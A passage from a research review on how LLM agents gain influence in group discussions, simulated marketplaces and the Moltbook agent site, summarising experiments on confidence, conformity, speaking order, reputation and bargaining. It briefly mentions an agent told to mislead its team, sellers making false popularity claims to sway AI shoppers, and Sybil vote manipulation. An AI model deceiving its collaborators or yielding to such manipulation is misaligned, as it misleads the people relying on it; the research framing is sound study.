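Bause, Niederle and colleagues (May 2026) used this model in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* to study which LLM agents gain influence. Groups of five agents discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds, and every agent could read all the others. There were 300 exam questions on many subjects, 300 questions from a test of social bias and 100 on common sense. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 Mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5. In some groups, the researchers gave the agents different roles, such as doctor or careless student, or different communication styles.

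They fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen parameters separately to each discussion and calculated each agent's weight in the final answer. An agent's competence was the amount of belief it had placed in the correct answer before the discussion, so it could vary by question. Confidence was 0 for an agent that spread its belief evenly over the options and 1 for an agent that was certain.

The agents usually reached agreement, and a few of them had most of the influence. An agent's confidence relative to the others predicted its influence better than any other variable, including its absolute confidence. Competent agents also tended to have more influence, but less reliably. Roles mattered too, as in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's networks, where an agent's role could matter more than the strength of its model. A statistical model using these and related variables explained about 70 per cent of the variation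 in influence. It also predicted with 90 per cent accuracy whether an agent would be the most influential, though with five agents, always answering "no" would be right 80 per cent of the time.

The most stubborn agents had the most influence. This is partly built into the measure, because stubbornness is used to calculate the weights, as the example with A shows. The model fitted the discussions closely, but it has 25 adjustable numbers for each five-agent discussion, so some of the variation between questions may be noise in the fit.

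The Friedkin–Johnsen model can also overstate an agent's influence when all the agents share a leaning. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues let 20 agents discuss contested topics for 80 rounds. The agents usually converged, but rarely because of the best-connected agents' starting opinions. A model without stubbornness, in which central agents have the most weight, predicted whether a group would end up for, against or neutral with 32 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing. Groups drifted against bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when most members started on the other side. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) found that adding a pull towards an opinion typical of the language model and topic reduced prediction error by up to 88 per cent. An agent that starts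 near that opinion will seem persuasive even though the others would have moved there anyway.

### When unequal influence beats an equal average

Bause and colleagues also worked out when a discussion that gives some agents more weight beats a simple average of everyone's starting beliefs. They measured error by the Brier loss, the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the truth. The loss of a weighted average equals the weighted average of the agents' own losses, minus a term for how much they disagree. Averaging benefits from disagreement because errors partly cancel. Shifting weight towards some agents is therefore worthwhile if, averaged over all questions,

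fall in the weighted average of the agents' losses > fall in the disagreement term

Suppose A, B and C discuss a question with two possible answers, and A favours answer X. An equal average of their initial beliefs gives X a probability of 0.5, so the loss is 0.5 whichever answer is right. Their discussion raises the probability to 0.62, for a loss of 0.29 if X is right and 0.77 if it is wrong. The discussion therefore does better than the equal average only if A is right in more than 56 per cent of such disagreements. If B and C adopted A's belief, A would have to be right more than 70 per cent of the time.

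A well-calibrated agent that is 90 per cent sure is right 90 per cent of the time, well above both thresholds. If A is right only half the time when it is 90 per cent sure, it still gains the same influence, and the group would do better to average its members' first answers without discussion.

Bause and colleagues also describe an ideal case in which each agent is an expert on its own share of the questions and undecided on the rest. With five agents, four options and experts who are 90 per cent sure, by their formula the group can follow an undecided agent instead of the expert up to 68 per cent of the time and still do better than by averaging all agents equally. The limit is this high because undecided agents don't favour any option, whereas an agent that is sure of a wrong answer does much more damage.

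In their experiments, discussion often beat the average, but sometimes did slightly worse when the agents had roles or special styles.

### Teams that compromise with their experts

Other experiments found that teams gave their best member too little influence. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents discuss a task for four rounds. In two tasks, the team ranked 15 items by usefulness, after a crash landing on the moon in one and a fire at sea in the other. In the third, it ranked candidates for student president. The researchers gave one agent all the expert information and compared the team's ranking with that agent's.

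| Task | Team's extra error, expert not named | Team's extra error, expert named |
|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 79% | 82% |
| Fire at sea | 56% | 59% |
| Student president | 99% | 74% |

Naming the expert helped little or not at all in two of the three tasks. In the transcripts for the moon and president tasks, teams did worse when members proposed compromises or the expert conceded, and better when the others deferred to the expert. Larger teams underperformed their expert by more. An agent instructed to mislead its team did little harm, possibly because the teams tended to compromise.

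The evidence from standard AI benchmarks is less clear. Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell 6 to 41 per cent short of an ideal that picks the right answer whenever any member has it. Compared with the best single model, teams without hints scored between 0.5 and 2 points lower on four benchmarks and 10.5 points lower on a mathematics test. When the researchers named the agent with the most expertise on each question, the team beat the best single model on four of the five. On the hardest benchmark, the gap with the ideal shrank from 41 to 24 per cent, so the agents did defer to a named expert, but not enough to close it.

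The type of task may explain why Bause and colleagues found a few dominant agents and Pappu and colleagues found compromise. A team ranking items can move a heating unit from 10th to 8th place to please everyone, but a team choosing one option cannot settle halfway between B and D. The ranking experiments also used older, smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In both studies, a better-informed agent helped the group only if it held its position.

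### Speaking first

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested whether speaking order affects a strong agent's influence. They put one strong agent in a group with two copies of a weaker model, using ten pairs of models and 798 questions. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds and then voted. They counted the strong agent as influential when it and the weaker agents would have given different answers alone and the group chose the strong agent's answer. They excluded cases where the group chose a third answer.

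The table also shows what happened when they changed the agents' personalities through their prompts.

| Set-up | Strong agent's influence | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent speaks first | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| Strong agent speaks last | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Last, with a disagreeable strong agent | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Last, with a disagreeable strong agent and agreeable weak ones | 71.4% | 67.2% |

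The strong agent won most disagreements even when it spoke last and was outnumbered, so capability mattered. But speaking last reduced its influence by 21 points. Making it less agreeable recovered about half of this loss. Also making the weak agents more agreeable increased its influence further but reduced accuracy, probably because the weak agents sometimes had something useful to add. The strong models averaged 62.3 per cent accuracy when working alone, less than any of these groups.

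The comparison does not isolate the effect of speaking first, because when the strong agent spoke last, it also faced two earlier messages from copies of the same model, which probably agreed with each other. Using three equally capable agents would separate the effect of speaking order from majority pressure.

Other studies differ on how general the effect is. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) reports that the agent that opened a two-sided debate won more often than chance, whichever side it argued. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the first speaker shifted attitudes in the early rounds, but most of that effect had faded by the closing remarks. Xu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which agents wrote their views independently and the views listed later had more influence. An early speaker may gain influence mainly because the others develop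 their reasoning in response to it, rather than because its message comes first in the text.

### Outnumbered agents

A capable agent can also lose its influence by giving in to a majority. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), 23 open-weight models first answered alone and then learned that several peers all gave a different answer. When the peers were wrong, the models abandoned a correct answer on 22.8 per cent of multiple-choice questions and on 71.0 per cent of questions where they had to recall a fact without options.

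Larger models are less likely to conform when their peers are wrong. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that when all seven peers were wrong, models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed in 7 per cent of cases and models with at most 4 billion in 28 per cent. A single dissenting peer did not reduce the small models' conformity, although it had greatly reduced conformity among people in Asch's experiments. The small models' rate fell to 3.5 per cent only when four of the seven peers gave the right answer. Small models therefore seem to go by how many peers support an answer, so a lone expert would have little chance of persuading them.

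*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of three LLM agents with 500 human group chats about logic puzzles. The agents followed majorities more often than people did and settled on an answer earlier. When exactly one agent started with the right answer, the group finished below that agent's initial score in 46 to 51 per cent of runs. Human groups that started with exactly one correct member did so at least as often, although there were only 96 of them. A correct minority usually prevailed only if it restated its answer early in the discussion.

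### Attention without persuasion

An agent can dominate a discussion without persuading anyone. *The Spiral of Attention* reports an experiment with 32 sessions and 1,152 messages that could count as replies. Some groups contained a Cynic, which responded with emotional negativity, and others a Contrarian, which raised logical objections. The Cynic received 60.8 per cent of all replies, against an expected 25 per cent, and the Contrarian received 34.4 per cent. The Gini coefficient of replies was 0.385 with the Cynic, 0.118 with the Contrarian and 0.026 in groups without a disruptive agent.

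The difference between the Cynic's groups and the ordinary ones is very large for such a small experiment, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the other agents replied to the Cynic without adopting its views. A network map based on replies would put the Cynic at the centre, while the Friedkin–Johnsen weights might show that it had little effect on the outcome. If a platform promoted agents according to the replies they received, the Cynic could gain even more attention, though no one agreed with it.

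### From one discussion to the next

An agent's influence is cumulative only if having influence in one discussion gives the agent more influence in later ones. This requires the agents to remember who prevailed, or the system to record it and use the record. The experiments by Bause et al., Pappu et al., Xu et al. and Tak et al. measure influence within separate discussions, so they do not test whether influence accumulates.

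An agent's lead can disappear even when agents remember past influence. *On a Modified DeGroot-Friedkin Model of Opinion Dynamics* (2015) describes the DeGroot–Friedkin model, in which an agent's influence on one issue becomes the weight it gives its own opinion on the next. Suppose three agents give their own opinions weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and divide the rest equally between the other two. The first agent has 50 per cent of the influence on the first issue, then 43, 38 and 36 per cent on the next three, and its lead eventually disappears. Influence makes an agent trust itself more, but does not make the others listen to it more. The feedback would be stronger if influence had both effects.

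There is some evidence that LLM agents respond to recorded status. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had pairs of agents rate film reviews and then see each other's ratings. When two copies of the same model had the labels "senior expert and team leader" and "junior trainee", the junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59 per cent of trials and the senior in 24 per cent. When the weaker of two different models had the senior label, each did so in about 75 per cent of trials. A record of past wins might have a similar effect, but Barkett assigned the labels rather than having the agents earn them.

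In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), five agents with memory of earlier games played 50 games of Avalon, in which players have secret roles. They formed lasting but not very distinctive impressions of one another, for example calling Charlie "subtle" 38 times and Diana 35 times. This shows that reputations can carry over between games, but not that a player who won one argument found it easier to win the next.

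The most direct test is in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026). Six agents answered questions. Each agent had one passage of text, and only two of the passages contained useful evidence. In each of three rounds, an algorithm chose whose answer each agent would read before revising its own. The algorithm learned from how good the revised answers were. After 40 questions, the researchers either kept or erased what it had learned, then gave the agents 40 new questions, with the useful evidence still going to the same two agents. They repeated this 12 times for each of two models.

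With the saved memory, agents consulted another evidence holder more often, by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen3 32B and 4.1 for Gemma 4 31B. Their choices also became slightly more concentrated in 11 of the 12 repetitions for each model. For Qwen, the spread of choices was like choosing evenly among 4.7 agents instead of 5.1. Answer quality did not clearly change. On a 100-point scale of word overlap with the correct answer, the estimated effect was −1.3 points for Qwen and +0.2 for Gemma, and both margins of error included zero.

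Chu and colleagues then tested a smaller model, Qwen3.5 9B, and moved the evidence to two different agents after the first 40 questions. Old memory lowered answer quality by 1.5 points when the evidence moved and by 0.1 points when it stayed with the same agents. The difference between these two effects was too uncertain to show that outdated memory caused the drop.

These results show that past usefulness can affect whom agents consult later, but not whether an agent that prevailed through confidence, stubbornness or speaking first would keep its influence. The algorithm checked every revised answer against the correct one, which most working systems cannot do. A system that recorded only whose answer the group adopted would reward a confident agent even when that agent was wrong.

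## Speed, reputation and earnings in markets of AI agents

An agent that wins an argument may gain nothing from it once the conversation ends. In a market, a job usually leaves the agent with a payment and an entry in its record, and either may help it win the next job. Three feedback loops could turn such gains into a lasting lead:

- **Speed:** an agent that answers first wins the job, and the win helps it answer first again.
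- **Reputation:** winning jobs builds the record that wins more jobs.
- **Earnings:** a capable agent earns more, buys more computing power and becomes more capable.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department in August 2026, treats the reputation and earnings loops as forms of "substrate capture". The substrate is what the agents share, such as marketplaces, registries, tools and informal norms. A few agents capture it when they gain disproportionate influence over it and that influence strengthens their position, making their advantage hard to correct. The framework cites an experiment as evidence that more capable agents get better deals, but it describes the step from higher earnings to more computing power as an extrapolation. It also notes that nobody has yet observed agents capturing their environment at scale.

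The table shows how much evidence there is for each link.

| Loop | Link | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Answering first wins the job | Measured in a simulated market |
| Speed | Winning makes the agent faster next time | Not tested in the experiments below |
| Reputation | A better record wins more jobs | Measured for claims of popularity; assumed in simulated markets |
| Reputation | More jobs improve the record | Depends on the platform's scoring rule |
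| Earnings | A more capable agent gets better deals | Measured in negotiations |
| Earnings | Higher earnings buy more computing power | Not tested in the experiments below |
| Earnings | More computing power improves the agent | Measured only as the effect of model size on bargaining |

### Answering first

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents represent restaurants or contractors. An assistant searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals with prices and pays for the one it accepts. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating, and gets value only from an order that provides all of them. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

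Assistants accepted the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, but the ratio is sensitive to small changes in how often the third proposal wins. If the first wins 90 per cent of the time, the ratio is 30 when the third wins 3 per cent of the time and 10 when it wins 9 per cent. The ratio was 4.5, below the reported range, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, because it chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first proposal in some conditions.

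The order of the search results mattered much less. When the researchers listed three identical businesses in varying order, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Only the small model Qwen3 4B had a strong preference, picking the third restaurant 57 per cent of the time and the third contractor 67 per cent. The stronger models treated options evenly when they saw them together, but they did not wait for later offers. A marketplace that delivered proposals in one batch might remove much of the advantage of speed.

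All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones. But more capable models may still have the bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every attempt at manipulation in the same market, yet it was among the models most prone to accept the first proposal. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), a more recent audit, found that AI shoppers choose the first product displayed too often. However, it also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and it tested the order of options on a page, which the stronger models in Magentic Marketplace handled well.

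Taking the first offer is reasonable if later ones are unlikely to be better. Acceptance rates do not show how much better a later offer must be to win. Buecheler and colleagues measured the strength of sales claims in terms of price. They showed an AI shopper two matched products, added a claim to one, and raised that product's price until the shopper chose it only half the time. For six types of claim, the shopper chose the product with the claim at least 95 per cent of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel this preference ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. Similarly, a first proposal that is accepted 95 per cent of the time might lose to a rival that is 2 per cent cheaper, or beat one that is 20 per cent cheaper.

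Customers appear to lose out. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists lead to more early offers from unsuitable businesses, which the assistants accept. This is plausible, but the longer lists may also have confused the models in other ways.

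A preference for the first proposal concentrates work on one agent only if that agent is consistently faster. Its speed then acts like a higher quality, q, in the urn model, and it wins most jobs even if past choices have no effect (β = 0). If ten equally good agents are each first equally often, they end up with equal shares, however strongly clients favour the first proposal.

A feedback loop would form only if winning made an agent faster, perhaps because it could pay for better hardware, or if clients returned to whichever agent served them last. Neither could happen in Magentic Marketplace, because nothing there depended on earlier orders. Winning could also slow an agent down by overloading it, though an operator can often prevent this by running more copies.

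### Stronger bargainers and what they earn

The framework cites an experiment from *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A buyer agent with a budget bargained with a seller agent that knew the wholesale cost of each product. The 50 products were real and included electronics, vehicles and houses. Each of nine models played both roles against every model, at five budget levels and with up to 30 rounds of bargaining.

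The researchers measured what a weaker agent costs its user by comparing 39 negotiations in which every pairing they examined reached a deal. When DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, the average discount from the retail price was 6.1 per cent. The table shows the discount when a weaker model took one of the roles.

| Weaker model | Discount when it bought from DeepSeek-R1 | Discount when it sold to DeepSeek-R1 |
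|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.1% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 11.3% |

Weak buyers paid about 1 to 2 per cent more on average than DeepSeek-R1 did, and weak sellers received 7 to 14 per cent less. The sellers' figures are percentages of the sale price, so the percentage loss of profit is larger. If a product costs the seller 70 per cent of the usual price, a 14 per cent lower price removes nearly half the profit. The averages mainly reflect the most expensive items, since the average payment was more than a million dollars.

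Among six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers. OpenAI's o3 got the largest discounts and gave the smallest, but it completed too few sales to earn the most. GPT-4.1 made the highest total profit as a seller, 13.3 times that of GPT-3.5, by combining good prices with more deals.

Buyers with larger budgets bargained less hard, which works against an earnings loop. They tended to accept a price once it was within their budget, although their instructions were to get the lowest price possible. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the least favourable budget level than at the most favourable. An agent that had grown rich might therefore negotiate worse deals, unless its operator hid the balance from it.

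No agent in the experiment kept its profits, so the rest of the loop is conjecture. As a simple model, suppose an agent reinvests all its earnings in computing power, and its earnings are proportional to its computing budget raised to the power a. This exponent plays the same role as β, so a richer agent's relative lead shrinks if a is below 1 and widens only if a is above 1. Larger models got better deals, which shows that a is above zero but not that it reaches 1.

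The value of extra computing power probably depends on the market. As a buyer, Qwen2.5 14B paid about 1 per cent less than the 7B version, which would save $1 on $100 headphones but $5,000 on a $500,000 house. Extra computing power is therefore more likely to pay for itself in expensive deals. It gives a lasting lead only if rivals cannot rent the same model.

### How a record wins jobs

The popularity counts in the song experiment were accurate, but agents also respond to popularity that a seller merely asserts. Buecheler and colleagues tested claims including "A popular choice" and "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers". They also tested Jev, a model that outputs not text but the probability of choosing a product. It resisted most claims, but not the strongest ones about popularity.

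In Magentic Marketplace, some businesses falsely advertised more than 50,000 satisfied customers. The claim brought them extra payments from small models such as GPT-OSS-20B, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 largely ignored it. Stronger models may discount such claims but still rely on a record that the platform keeps.

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a labour market with such a record. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. The platform scores each bid in proportion to

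reputation^0.6 × (client's budget / bid)^0.4

It then adds some random noise and matches agents to jobs, up to a maximum number per agent. Reputation, which ranges from 0 to 1, is separate for each type of job. The platform keeps a total of positive evidence, r, and one of negative evidence, s. After a job of quality y, also between 0 and 1, it updates them:

r → λr + y  and  s → λs + (1 − y)

reputation = (r + W × a) / (r + s + W)

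Here a is the average standard in the community, W is the weight given to that average, and λ determines how much old evidence still counts. With λ = 0.85, W = 1 and a = 0.5, a newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.5. If every job it does has a quality of 0.9, its reputation rises to 0.70 after one job and 0.84 after ten, but never exceeds 0.85.

Unlike the count on agent 7's task board, this record measures how well an agent has worked recently, so after about ten jobs, further wins add almost nothing. An established agent still has a considerable advantage over a newcomer. An agent with a reputation of 0.5 has to bid about 55 per cent less than one with 0.85 to get the same score. But the newcomer can win by undercutting, and it can also improve its reputation without being hired, because agents that train or fail to win a bid take a test, and the platform adds the result to their record.

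In a version with 100 agents that acted at random, work was highly concentrated when there was only one type of job, with a Gini coefficient of 0.70. With 64 types, the coefficient fell to 0.24 because different agents could build reputations in different specialities. Work was more concentrated when agents could take many jobs at once, since those with the best reputations could then accept every job they were likely to win. These results show the effects of the market's rules rather than the behaviour of LLM agents.

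Chiu and colleagues then let eight LLMs compete with two fixed strategies for 100 rounds. An equal share of the work would have been 10 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B won 15.0 per cent, GPT-5 won 14.2 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick came last with 3.7 per cent. The Gini coefficient of the shares is about 0.20, far from a monopoly. However, the market listed 16 jobs per round and each agent could take at most three, so no agent could have won more than about 19 per cent. The shares are also averages over ten runs, which would hide a strong leader if a different agent led each time.

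Reputation had little effect on the ranking, and its correlation with market share was only about 0.2 across the ten competitors. GPT-5 came second despite a below-average reputation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came fifth despite having the highest. GPT-OSS-120B led mainly by underbidding the others. Its winning bids averaged 55 per cent of the client's budget, compared with 73 to 91 per cent for the other competitors.

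In another test, established agents did hold off new competitors. At round 30, the researchers swapped the budgets so that a poorly paid type of job became well paid. Agents whose prompt encouraged planning moved into the newly valuable work, but returned to their old speciality when the incumbents outcompeted them. The incumbents may have had better skills as well as better records, so this does not show that reputation alone protected them.

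### Reputations that models learn in training

An agent may enter a market with an advantage that no platform has recorded, because its name is already familiar to the models choosing among agents. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs favour familiar sources. They gave 12 models a choice between two news stories, research papers or product offers with equivalent content but different sources, and asked which was better. If only content mattered, each source would win about half the time.

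Several models had strong, predictable preferences, which were generally stronger in the larger models. Models with strong preferences tended to favour the same sources. The preferences also varied sensibly with the subject. The models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96 per cent of the time for health papers but only 19 per cent for computer vision papers. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97 per cent of the time for electronics and 51 per cent for groceries. A known name can therefore be useful evidence of quality when an agent can't check it directly.

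But the preferences can also be arbitrary. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 per cent of the time when it appeared under its full name, but only 53 per cent when it appeared under its handle on X. Some models favoured sources with more followers, while others favoured those with fewer. Telling the models to ignore the source had little effect.

If these preferences extend to AI agents, resetting the scores on a platform would leave well-known agents with much of their advantage. A new agent would be disadvantaged until developers trained models on text that mentioned it. Over time, popular agents could also attract more coverage, which would make the next generation of models favour them even more. Khan and colleagues did not test this. Their sources were publishers and shops, most of the models were small, and the experiments do not show whether fame or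 quality created the preferences.

### Simulated markets in which early leads faded

Two other simulations found little sign that early leaders keep newcomers or weaker agents down. The first is Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Holos*, which describes a platform designed to host millions of agents. It assigns jobs partly on the basis of credit, which it updates by a rule that amounts to

new credit = 15 + 0.85 × (credit gained from successes − credit lost from failures)

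In a shared task, an agent gains or loses credit through the agents that come before it, and agents with more credit have more to pass on. This could favour agents with well-regarded partners. Every agent gets the 15 points, including one with no record. The section on random and reserved exposure discusses this form of head start.

The researchers ran simulations of 1,000 epochs, or rounds of updating, and added one excellent and one weak agent at epoch 500. The excellent newcomer's credit rose quickly, and over the remaining epochs it received more work than weaker agents present from the start. The weak newcomer's credit soon fell. In another simulation, with agents whose abilities varied evenly, the ranking by total revenue matched the ranking by ability almost perfectly after about 200 epochs of 100 tasks each.

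Several design choices help to explain this:

- The platform judged every task, and the simulation fixed each agent's ability in advance, so incumbents could not improve through experience.
- An agent's own previous credit does not enter the formula directly, so credit does not simply pile up.
- Failures reduce credit, so a popular but mediocre agent has more chances to lose it. Mediocre agents sometimes fell below malicious ones for this reason, because they received more work and so failed more often.

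The newcomer was also clearly better than the agents it overtook. Such an agent eventually wins in the urn model when β is 1 or below, so its success does not rule out cumulative advantage. A harder test would introduce a newcomer only slightly better than the leader, or just as good.

Work was also unevenly distributed in the simulated market, where excellent agents competed with mediocre and malicious ones and received 87.5 per cent of the work by the end. This concentration matched capability, but the group figure does not show whether the excellent agents shared the work evenly or one of them took most of it through early luck.

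Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 20 agents that competed for five tasks in each of 50 rounds. Every agent started with a reputation of 0.5 and finished between 0.43 and 0.56. The platform scores agents by adding points for matching skills and reputation and subtracting points for unfinished work. If the three weights are equal, one extra unfinished task lowers an agent's score as much as a drop in reputation from 1 to 0. A leading agent therefore soon has too much unfinished work to get the highest score. The researchers report that a few agents dominated at first and that work later became more evenly spread.

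The narrow range of reputations is weak evidence of how the work was divided. After each task, an agent's reputation becomes a weighted average of its old reputation and its latest performance score, so two agents of equal ability will have similar reputations even if one does ten times as many tasks. With 250 tasks shared among 20 agents, each agent's reputation also had only about 12 chances, on average, to move from its starting value.

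Some of the figures also seem inconsistent. Qi and colleagues report an average task quality of 0.82, which should have pulled reputations well above 0.5 unless delays lowered the scores or reputations updated very slowly. In their worked example, three agents have reputations of 0.72, 0.76 and 0.84 at rounds 31 and 32, far above the highest final reputation. GPT-4 ran the agents, but a formula based on their skills and workload decided whether each task succeeded, so the simulation is better evidence for the effect of a workload penalty than for how LLM agents would perform or judge one another.

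Both simulations assume that the platform learns how good each piece of work was. Real marketplaces often depend on client reports, which one operator with many identities could fake. Even honest reports may be incomplete. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that when LLMs pass on and summarise opinions about other agents, they give praise more weight than criticism.

Suppose one agent succeeds in 80 per cent of its jobs and another in 60 per cent, but half of all failures go unreported. Their recorded success rates will be 89 and 75 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. The better agent still has the better record, but it will take longer to overtake a rival with an early lead.

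## What the Moltbook platform shows about unequal attention

In the simulated markets, researchers chose the agents, the jobs and the scoring rules. On Moltbook, a public discussion site for AI agents, thousands of people set up their own agents and let them interact. Attention became very unequal within days, but the published figures do not show whether early attention led to more attention later.

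### How the site works

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a close copy of Reddit, with topic communities called submolts. Agents write posts, comment on them, and vote them up or down. Votes add to the author's "karma", and the feed can rank posts by a score based on their votes. A post with many votes can therefore become easier to find, which is one possible route to cumulative advantage.

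According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program on the owner's computer. Every 30 minutes, an agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through steps such as reading the feed and perhaps commenting on a post. The site's advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became a step in the checklist.

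Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents within weeks, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that only 184,909 had posted or commented by 6 October 2026. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. By October, agents were still writing about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents were joining in. Meta bought the site in March 2026, according to a Reuters report that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite.

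### How unequal attention was

Most of the measurements come from Moltbook's first two weeks. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five communities that have the same names on Moltbook and Reddit. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covered twelve days of the whole site, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covered the first three and a half days. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) mapped who had replied to whom by 2 February.

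In the table, a link runs from one agent to another if the first replied to the second's post or comment. The link counts as returned if the second also replied to the first.

| Measure | Result | Period in 2026 | Sample | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments written | Gini 0.84 (Reddit: 0.47) | 27 Jan to 9 Feb | 5,042 agents, 81,083 Reddit users | Goyal and colleagues |
| Posts and comments written | Gini 0.839 | 27 to 31 Jan | 6,159 agents | Holtz |
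| Upvotes received | Gini 0.992 | 28 Jan to 8 Feb | 15,083 agents | Price and colleagues |
| Incoming interactions | Nearly half go to the top tenth | Up to 2 Feb | 17,417 agents | Hou and Ji |
| Links returned | 1.0% | 28 Jan to 8 Feb | 14,067 agents | Price and colleagues |
| Links returned | 3.3% | 27 Jan to 9 Mar | 1.15 million links | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| Links returned | 19.7% | 27 to 31 Jan | 5,981 agents | Holtz |

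The first two rows describe how much agents wrote, not how much attention they got. The comparison with Reddit also exaggerates the difference. Everyone counted wrote at least one text, and Reddit users averaged only 2.3, so their Gini coefficient could not have exceeded about 0.57. Moltbook agents averaged 14.8 texts, so theirs could have reached 0.93. The Reddit sample also leaves out most of the site, so a person who writes constantly elsewhere on Reddit may appear in it as a one-time contributor. Still, the top 1 per cent wrote 47.7 per cent of the texts on Moltbook and only 13.5 per cent on Reddit, where the share could have been much higher even with the low average.

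Upvotes are closer to a measure of attention, but their Gini coefficient depends heavily on a few accounts. It falls from 0.992 to 0.837 without the 16 accounts that received the most upvotes. The counts also look unreliable. Price and colleagues recorded a post with 886,840 upvotes. The highest count Zerhoudi and colleagues found was 7,858, although their data cover the same days and another month. The averages in Price and colleagues' study imply about 4.4 million upvotes on some 20,000 posts, while Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.2 million on 1.3 million posts. Moltbook may have removed false votes between the two studies, or the later crawl may have missed the most popular posts.

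The top tenth of agents received a much larger share of links than chance would produce. If the 161,320 links in Hou and Ji's network had been distributed among the agents at random, the top tenth would have received about 16 per cent.

The figures for returned links differ partly because the studies counted different things. Price and colleagues had only direct comments on posts, at most 100 per post, so they treat their figure of 1 per cent as a lower bound. Holtz included replies to comments and up to 1,000 comments per post. Many agents also left too soon to answer anyone, since the median time between an agent's first and last action was two and a half minutes. All three figures suggest that most attention was not returned, but they are not evidence that the same agents kept receiving it.

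It is also unclear how much of this attention was influence. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a program that classifies arguments and found that 64.6 per cent of comments neither supported, disputed nor rephrased the post above them. One post had two upvotes and, by the site's own count, 99,463 comments.

### Other explanations for the figures

An agent that posts ten times as often may get ten times the attention even if each of its posts gets no more than anyone else's. The most prolific agent in Goyal and colleagues' sample wrote 4,219 texts in two weeks. But volume cannot fully explain the inequality in upvotes, because upvotes were much more unequally distributed than posts, which had a Gini coefficient of 0.601.

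Scripts and templates can also concentrate attention. Holtz found that 34.1 per cent of messages were exact duplicates and that seven templates accounted for 16.1 per cent of everything agents wrote. A script that leaves the same comment under every post gives the most comments to whoever posts most, regardless of popularity. Other spam can target particular posts. De Marzo and colleagues identified 33,578 posts, 0.8 per cent of the total, that bots had flooded with roughly 10 million comments, about half of all those collected. They excluded these posts from their analysis.

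The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and that the site could not prevent mass registration. One person could therefore use dozens of Sybil identities to upvote the same post. The public data include vote totals but not voters' names, so researchers can't check how often this happened.

Some karma does not seem to have come from ordinary voting. The account with the most karma, about 235,000, had written four posts. Even if each post had received the highest vote count in the data that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, they would total only about 31,000. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that someone allocated the karma from outside, but it could also be left over from votes that the site later deleted.

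The ranking algorithm is a different kind of explanation. A feed that puts high-scoring posts first would create cumulative advantage even if the agents ignored popularity and commented on whatever came first. The feedback would then come from the site's ranking rule, so changing the order of the feed would weaken it, but hiding the vote counts would not.

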